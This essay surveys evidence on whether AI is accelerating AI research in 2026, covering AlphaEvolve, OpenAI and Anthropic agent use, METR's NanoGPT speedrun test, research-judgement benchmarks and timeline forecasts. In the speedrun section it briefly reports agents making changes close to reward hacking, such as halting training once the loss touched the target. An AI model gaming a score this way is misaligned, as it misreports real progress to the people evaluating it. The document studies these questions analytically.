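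Patel's best argument is that models can't practise some kinds of work in advance. A developer can run a thousand copies of a programming task but not of an election, a court case or a new business, so a model has to learn these from scarce, ambiguous experience. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and thinks it wasteful that the models learn almost nothing from it. A longer context can help one agent on one project, but it can't hold the experience of millions of users.

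Developers learn something from how people use their models. OpenAI listed material from users among GPT-5's training data, and it has been releasing new models every few months. This lets the company keep learning without the deployed model itself learning, and new releases come far too slowly to help an agent with a mistake it made earlier the same day.

By early December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to offer a general-purpose model that keeps updating its own weights as it works. Read strictly, Douglas's forecast had therefore not come true with less than a month left. If the forecast requires only that models can retain and use what they learn during a long project, Astra's notes and its performance on ARC-AGI-3 are real progress. They give Lambert's position more support than it had in 2025, but they don't show that notes can replace months of experience.

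Patel still argued on November 24, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that models' missing learning abilities impair their productivity. He called it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. Eleven days earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he had forecast AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. These views are compatible because he expects AI systems to take over AI research first, and they could then work on problems such as continual learning.

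## Using AI to search for new methods

To find a better training method, researchers come up with an idea, write the code, run an experiment, judge the result and, if it is good enough, build the change into the next large training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds less obvious work, such as writing evaluations and catching bugs or misaligned behaviour while a model trains. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

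AI agents now do much of the work in the middle of this loop. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories, monitor experiments and fix broken infrastructure. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a model.

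### Evolving programs

If a program can score the results, software can run most of the loop without people. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in May 2025, improves programs by a kind of evolution. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function. The software then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others for inspiration.
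2. A Gemini model reads them and proposes a change to the parent's code.
3. The software runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It stores the new program and its score in the database.

Programs with high scores become parents more often. The database also keeps some weaker programs that work differently, because a later change may turn one of them into the best. The search can work even if most of the language model's proposals don't help, as long as the scoring function reliably picks out the few that do.

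Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made that piece of code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code accounted for only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. These are small percentages of very large computing bills, and the savings recur with every run. A frontier lab is therefore already using evolutionary program search, at least to make existing computations faster.

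Using AI to find new training methods is harder than using it to speed up matrix multiplication, because the results are harder to score. Software can time a matrix multiplication in seconds and check its output. A change to pretraining may look good in a small run but fail in a large one, so scoring it accurately could cost millions of dollars.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's September 2026 account mostly measures how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at OpenAI's public prices, and researchers in the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025.

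OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. Researchers now ask their colleagues for technical support less often, and one team has stopped holding office hours for it.

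The pace of research is hard to infer from these figures. An agent-workday measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that finds a serious bug. OpenAI's supply of chips also grew along with its use of agents, and more chips would have allowed more experiments even without the agents. The company also warns that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and increasingly limit the pace of research.

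Agents still need supervision, and real research is messier than a benchmark with automatic scoring. Agents' success rate generally rose between January and July, but someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that the length of the real tasks that agents inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted.

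### Agents and people on the same problem

Comparing people and agents directly requires a problem on which both have spent known amounts of money. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human for budgets below that level and worse value for budgets above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, which comes to roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The horizon is then the budget x that solves:

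agent's improvement in % = x / $2,500

METR gave each of six models a budget of up to $10,000, including GPU costs, and started them from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record most, by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. Each of these two improvements was roughly what a person achieves in one or two contributions.

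The apparent progress by the two weakest models was only noise. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants will find some that look faster by luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If 650 equally good programs each ran once, the fastest would appear about three standard deviations faster than average. METR therefore reran the promising solutions at least 40 times, which reduces the noise in the average time more than sixfold.

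The speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's were fit to merge into the shared program. GPT-5.5 found one good improvement, a faster way to load data, by measuring how long each training step took. But the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and considered them less useful for other models than the changes people tend to make. Some of the rejected changes were close to reward hacking, such as stopping training as soon as the loss happened to touch the target.

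METR says the gains are limited because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. An agent may beat a person with the first $1,000, but a second run mostly searches the same possibilities, while a person can move on to a different kind of idea.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, which METR could estimate only roughly:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
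|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Contributors had spent about $250,000 worth of time on the speedrun, so even the highest of these figures is a small part of the total. The test leaves out people working with agents, which is how most AI-assisted research happens. It also predates GPT-6 Astra and its successors, which may do much better. The models METR tested did improve a training recipe on their own, but at small scale and with small gains.

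### Choosing what to try

Agents have done better where the target is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Like AlphaEvolve, they could try something, see the score and try again.

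Choosing between research ideas without testing them is a different skill. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

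With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The original 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the later scores don't establish that models have got worse. But the scores give no sign that this kind of judgement improves as models get better at other tasks. The labels record which project experts prefer, not which would have succeeded, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right.

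Small differences in judgement matter more when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose a laboratory narrows eight proposals down to one in three rounds of paired comparisons. A judge who is right in 77% of comparisons will pick the best proposal 46% of the time (0.77^3). A judge who is right in 60% will pick it 22% of the time, and choosing at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. A laboratory with a poor judge can compensate by testing more of the proposals, but that takes more compute.

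The speedrun shows this trade-off. The two contributors METR interviewed set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For most of the agents, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost. METR thinks its setup encouraged waste by giving the agents constant access to 32 GPUs. A better setup would therefore narrow the gap, but a researcher who can rule out a bad idea without testing it would still save the cost of the experiment.

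### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times faster. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.5 and s = 10, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and even instant coding would only double the pace. A ten-week project would take five and a half weeks, five of them spent reading results, discussing plans and waiting for experiments.

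Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for research. Kwa notes that if other work took half of researchers' time and were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the amount of code, because researchers would soon have nothing useful left to write. With a strict bottleneck, an eightfold increase would require coding to have taken at least seven eighths of their time.

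Kwa concludes that researchers can partly replace other work with code, for instance by testing several ideas instead of deliberating over one, and that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The argument assumes that a line of code today is as useful and concise as one written before 2025. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument because agents can easily write long programs. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

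People's own estimates of how much AI helps their work vary widely. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated the benefit. Anthropic employees using the strongest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

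In an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by Anthropic's capability index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain about this figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that share is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

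This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up frontier research by more than a little. A twelvefold gain on half the work would also produce a speedup of 1.85, so the employees' estimates need not conflict with METR's, although nobody has shown that half is the right share. Infobae notes that the true acceleration could be smaller, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

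Most of the speedup came from agents that assist people. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### When chips are the bottleneck

If a laboratory's chips are already busy, more ideas only lengthen the queue of experiments. This limits AI agents as much as human researchers, since even a thousand very capable agents would have to wait for the same test run. The limit is most serious for ideas such as recurrent depth, whose strengths or faults may only show in large models.

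OpenAI's researchers do seem to have plenty of experiments waiting for chips. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the affected kinds of reinforcement learning work used 59.2% fewer GPUs for Astra-class models. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, though the figures don't show how valuable that work was.

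How much a shortage of chips slows research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute, ten times as many researchers with the same chips make no extra progress. If progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute, ten times the labour with the same chips gives about 3.2 times the progress. Nobody has measured which assumption better fits a frontier laboratory. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident.

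The main reply is that better ideas save compute. If a new method reaches the same result with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from models between 2019 and 2025, which multiply to about 44-fold. A small experiment that would have cost $44,000 with the older models and data would cost about $1,000 with the newer ones.

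Magic, a company with far fewer chips than the largest laboratories, has relied on such savings. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. The company then used ten times as much compute to train a model with lower perplexity than any public open base model. A model can do well on a perplexity test because its training text suits that test, so the 50-fold saving may not carry over to other abilities. Even a tenfold saving would let a small laboratory run experiments that it could not otherwise afford.

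Whether savings can feed on themselves depends on how quickly new ones get harder to find. METR uses a standard model of research:

growth rate of efficiency = R · A^(−β)

A is the efficiency already achieved, R is the research effort, and β measures how much harder each further gain becomes. If laboratories put their savings back into research and R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). Progress then speeds up if β is below 1 and slows if it is above 1. In the speedrun, a 1% gain required about as much labour when training took three minutes as when it took a minute and a half, so β was close to zero.

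That result favours acceleration, but METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The speedrun's experiments also need unusually little compute. Frontier laboratories tend to use the compute they save to train larger models, and tests that reliably predict how a method will work in those models have to grow as well. Better ideas therefore ease the limit on compute without removing it, and they ease it most for methods whose benefits already show in small runs.

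### Pachocki's expectation for 2027

Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could start arriving "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal. In his essay for OpenAI, he describes most other methods as ways of using what pretraining has produced, so he would expect such advances to improve models broadly.

His main evidence is mathematics, where OpenAI's models went quickly from few notable results to many. He thinks deep learning research could change similarly because it has often overlooked simple ideas for years. He also points out that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

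Researchers have missed simple ideas before. Weight decay is an old technique, but only in 2025 did Kim and colleagues show how much using about 30 times the usual amount helps a model when training text is limited. Muon, the optimizer behind Kimi K2, was invented for the NanoGPT speedrun. An agent that tried thousands of such changes in small models might find more that help, and a single good one could justify the whole search.

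But mathematics is an easier case, because a proof checker can confirm a proof without anyone training a large model, while a new pretraining method has to be tested in increasingly expensive runs. The speedrun agents mostly adjusted settings, and the results on *TASTE* give little reason to think that models can pick out the few ideas worth a large run. For Pachocki's forecast to come true, models would need either better judgement than these tests found or the capacity to run so many cheap experiments that judgement matters less. Newer models and larger data centres make the second more plausible.

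The recent fall in OpenAI's loss is weak evidence for the forecast, because the company credits automation with only part of it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve automated research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The break that Cotra and Denain found in the curve dates from about the same time. A few larger runs on chips that had become available in the meantime could account for the rest. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute. If it kept falling at the same pace through 2027 without equally rapid growth in compute, that would be much better evidence for Pachocki's forecast.

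## How well the next advances can be forecast

People who forecast AI predict how capable models will become, which method will get them there, or when it will happen. These forecasts should be scored separately, because the same person can be right about one and wrong about another. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people expected general-purpose AI to come from agents trained from scratch on harder and harder tasks (*The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, 2026). Those agents became superhuman at the games they trained on, but general ability came from predicting text. Developers have since returned to training agents, now starting from pretrained models. So someone in 2017 could have been right about where AI was heading but chosen the wrong method, or the right method too early.

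Dario Amodei made a similar distinction when he spoke to Patel, in *Dario Amodei* (2026). He said overall progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but he doubted that he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". This is his own recollection, so it is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Forecasts written down at the time are better evidence.

### Scoring the forecasts made around GPT-5

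Newport argued in August 2025 that larger pretraining runs were bringing diminishing gains. The investor who blogs as lt3000 (2025) went further that October, writing that progress was "rapidly slowing" and that scaling laws were starting to break down. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* claims more narrowly that the best models were improving only slowly outside coding.

These writers correctly noticed that OpenAI's pretraining loss had hardly moved in almost three years, but they mistook a pause for a limit. As a comment on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* points out, a scaling law describes how loss depends on compute, so a company that lacks the chips for a bigger run hasn't disproved it. The claim about coding was closer to the truth. Gains did spread beyond coding in 2026, but the most striking ones came in mathematics and cybersecurity, where software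 can check much of the work. lt3000 also expected the gap between AI companies' costs and revenues to end in a financial reckoning. No such reckoning had stopped the largest training runs by December 2026, but one still could.

Epoch AI did much better. In September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, partly because of the chips OpenAI was about to receive. The prediction came true with GPT-6 Astra's record training run. Epoch AI also warned that the return to growth in training compute might not last long, and it isn't yet clear whether it will. But it didn't predict what a model trained with that much compute would be able to do.

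Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lengthened his timelines when GPT-5 came out, and explained in the comments at Redwood Research that the update covered 2025 as a whole, not just that model. His reading of that year holds up. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and they later raised that figure to 75%. Greenblatt's reading of 2025 was a poor guide to 2026, however. According to Mowshowitz, he expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, whereas METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9. It is too early to judge his dates for the full automation of AI research.

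The most detailed sceptical forecast came from Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, which appeared five months before GPT-5. It makes several claims that later events can test:

- GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. Many disappointed users would have agreed in August 2025, but the measurements point the other way. Even o3, which GPT-5 replaced, had a bigger lead over GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index than GPT-4.5 had over GPT-4o.
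- GPT-6 would bring "nothing paradigm-shifting". This was wrong, at least in mathematics.
- Models would probably beat the benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2025. They did so in 2026, so the direction was right and the date too early.
- Reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Computer-checked proofs of open problems have refuted this.
- Reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond tasks that are easy to check. This is still undecided, and it is the strongest part of the case.
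- No known method would lead to artificial general intelligence. This too remains open.

Ruthenis also said, more clearly than most sceptics or optimists, which result would count most against his forecast. He didn't expect long chains of thought to "solve" mathematics, but wrote that if they did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Models haven't solved all of mathematics, but they have come much closer than he expected.

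At the end of 2025, Raschka predicted extensions of RLVR and more test-time compute in 2026, and continual learning in 2027. The 2026 part was largely right, with Kimi's trained teams of agents and OpenAI's "max" and "ultra" settings as examples. He also thought developers would begin scoring a model's explanations as well as its answers, but there is still little public evidence of that at the frontier. His prediction about continual learning was bolder, since he admitted that the field had seen no substantial breakthrough. He expected Google to release a text diffusion model that would be fast but weaker than its best models, and DiffusionGemma fits that description.

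The list deliberately excluded the scaling of pretraining, so it could be right about the methods it named and still omit one of the largest changes of 2026, the renewed fall in pretraining loss. Raschka and Epoch AI made their best forecasts when they extended what developers were already doing. That approach is useful for planning a year ahead, but it helps little in spotting a method that nobody has yet made work.

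### From a trend to a date

Most forecasts of dates extend a trend. METR's time horizon, the length of programming task that a model completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially. If it starts at h0 and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

horizon = h0·2^(t/d)

GPT-5's time horizon was two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Reaching a working month from there takes 6.2 doublings, and a working year takes 9.8. The table gives the resulting dates if the horizon doubles every 6.1 months, as measured between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or every four months.

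| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6.1 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | November 2028 | July 2030 |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolate METR's time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. They define this as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. Modest changes in the assumptions move the predicted date by almost three years, which they call a huge weakness of the method. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will start doubling faster. Some of Greenblatt's readers objected that METR's tasks cover only a narrow part of real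 software engineering.

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They track the speedup minus one, since a speedup of 1 means AI gives no help. If AI doubles a programmer's speed, this measure is 1. When the measure doubles to 2, the programmer works three times as fast. This is closer to what the forecast is about, but it depends on programmers' estimates of their own productivity, which have often been too high.

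The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids relying on one kind of task. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores:

expected score = σ(a·(C − D))

The index has no ceiling, because harder benchmarks still separate models that reach the top of easier ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. A single score can't show how models differ between fields. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on the software engineering version, 167 to 164.

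The slope of such a trend is also less certain than it looks. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold, but other reasonable choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. When models from all developers were included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

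A change in the trend matters even more than uncertainty about its slope. Suppose that OpenAI's best log-perplexity is 0.76 and someone wants to know when it will reach 0.68, the far end of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. The loss has to fall by 0.08. At the rate that held until February 2026, this takes:

0.08 / 0.022 per year = 3.6 years

At the rate since then, it takes:

0.08 / 0.156 per year = 0.51 years, or about six months

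Extrapolating from November 2026 gives mid-2030 at the slower rate or May 2027 at the faster one. Someone making this calculation in January 2026 would have had only the slower rate, and fitting the line more carefully would not have revealed the change in rate. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data and could also change.

Even if forecasters correctly predicted when a model would reach a given loss, they still would not know what it could do. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote of OpenAI's chart that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

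### Why methods are harder to forecast than levels

A forecast of overall capability can be right no matter which method succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 methods have worked in small models and each has an independent 3% chance of proving useful at the frontier. The probability that at least one succeeds is 95% (1 − 0.97^100), but a forecast that names a particular method has a 97% chance of being wrong. A method that looks promising in a small experiment can fail at the frontier for many reasons. The gain may be noise, it may shrink as models grow, or training may become unstable, as it did in the first two large runs of Geiping's looped model. Some other methods look useless in small models and help only in large ones.

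Secrecy makes the odds of an advance harder to learn. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions to the METR study by saying that an account of what was driving the speedup risked giving competitors a "roadmap". That is a reasonable argument, but without such details outsiders can't check old forecasts about methods. For example, anyone who predicted in 2025 that looped transformers would reach the frontier may have been right, since GPT-6 Astra may use them, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

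Forecasters can still ask how likely it is that at least one of several directions will succeed. Take five that remain unproven at the frontier: continual learning, long latent reasoning, concept prediction, world models for agents, and learning without human data. Suppose that each has a 15% chance of a breakthrough in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.85^5 = 56%

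If they all succeed or fail together, it is only 15%, though the expected number of breakthroughs is 0.75 in both cases.

The truth probably lies in between, because the five directions share some obstacles, such as the need for chips to run large experiments. Suppose there is a 50% chance of enough spare chips in a given year, that each direction then has an independent 30% chance of a breakthrough, and that none can succeed without the chips. Each direction still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance of at least one breakthrough is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7^5), or 42%. AI systems that can do research could also speed up several directions at once, bringing breakthroughs close together. A long list of promising methods therefore raises the chance of a breakthrough by less than it would if the methods were independent.

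### The mathematics of 2026

Progress in mathematics shows how quickly AI can exceed expectations. Dwarkesh Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school contest in 2024. In 2025, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026, models began solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that few people had tried. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem followed on September 8. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Patel, the model solved it in 88 hours.

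In October OpenAI posted solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. Its model had attempted about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The same month, AI systems refuted several standard conjectures about how hard computational problems are. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

People who followed the field closely did not expect this so soon. Patel's *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026, has a chapter titled "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer". A few months later, a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem was still hypothetical in Patel's *Grant Sanderson*, which includes a chapter on whether people would understand an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

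Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. So most mathematicians were still using AI as an assistant, if at all, just before it solved one of the most famous problems in their field.

Benchmarks gave some warning, since scores on difficult problems were rising quickly. But nobody could tell from those scores when models that could solve problems with known answers would start solving open ones. OpenAI's long run of attempts at open problems gave little warning, because models can get steadily better at each step of a proof without visible results until they start completing whole proofs.

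Forecasters also misjudged what such results would mean. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that an AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem was the "time to panic". He criticises people who now dismiss the milestone and name a new one. But milestones can be less informative than they seemed in advance. Patel once asked Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, whether a system that could win an Olympiad gold medal would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson answered, correctly, that it would be just another benchmark. People can fairly change their view of what a milestone means, as long as they explain why and don't do it every time a model passes one.

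### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its published dates several times, first later and then earlier:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and reaches superintelligence in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
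| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The December figure comes from The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and the April 2026 one from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestones differ, so the rows don't form a single series. Kokotajlo also says the group's estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. Still, the estimates of a project devoted almost entirely to this question moved by years within months. Other forecasters have had the same trouble. One, commenting on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), corrected his own figures after examining them more closely and admitted, "My views aren’t that stable on reflection".

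In the latest and largest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as a system that would let a company do better with no human researchers than with the best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

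Their main reason is METR's report, which implies that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance. They then tried several ways of projecting the new figures forward:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
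- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their old model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

The agreement among these projections is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on the same company's recent progress. If METR's estimate is too high, several of them will be wrong at once. METR's figure for all developers was 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration too, it contributed a factor of about 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. The February date also has a weakness, because it comes from the small fraction of simulated futures in which the old model matched the unexpected result, possibly for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know why their model was wrong.

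Patel reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence the better part of a decade away. He now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years off, and that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He gives three main reasons:

- AI already speeds up research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February.
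- Models succeed in mathematics through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Patel thinks AI research has many discoveries of that kind waiting, and cites an argument by Anthropic's Sholto Douglas that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier.
- Mathematicians want understanding and new concepts, which Toby Ord says there is very little evidence that AI can supply. AI companies mostly just want to know what works.

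The third reason is the most original and answers Ord's objection well, but checking a training method at full scale still costs far more than checking a proof.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving AI research with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. An explosion would require many successive improvements, each making the next possible, before the process ran out, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence in that.

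Whether the explosion comes by 2029 will not settle which of them is the better forecaster. If it comes, a forecaster who said 50% will have given the outcome 2.5 times the probability that one who said 20% did. If it doesn't, the one who said 20% will have given the outcome 1.6 times the probability that the other did. Erdil's predictions for 2027 offer an earlier test. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed.

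Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), falls between the two camps. He gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He also thinks many forecasters are only now absorbing what the companies had been saying for months. He considers it a mistake to make a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or one that assumes they won't. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) similarly advises keeping wide error bars, and that advice has held up better than most of the specific dates.

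### What could break the trends

Chip supply is the easiest constraint to measure. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), partly because factories that made graphics chips for games could switch to AI. That switch can happen only once, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A hundredfold increase in compute, the old gap between GPT generations, takes 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth and five years at 2.5-fold. Better efficiency can make up some of the difference, and Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year.

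Money could run short before chips do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Five more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $170 billion a year. Revenue or investors would have to cover that, and Burry is among those who doubt that the spending will pay off. A loss of funding would hit the largest training runs hardest and do less harm to research on better recipes, much of which starts with small experiments.

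Companies or governments could also deliberately slow development. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) describes Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out what legislation should contain and what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

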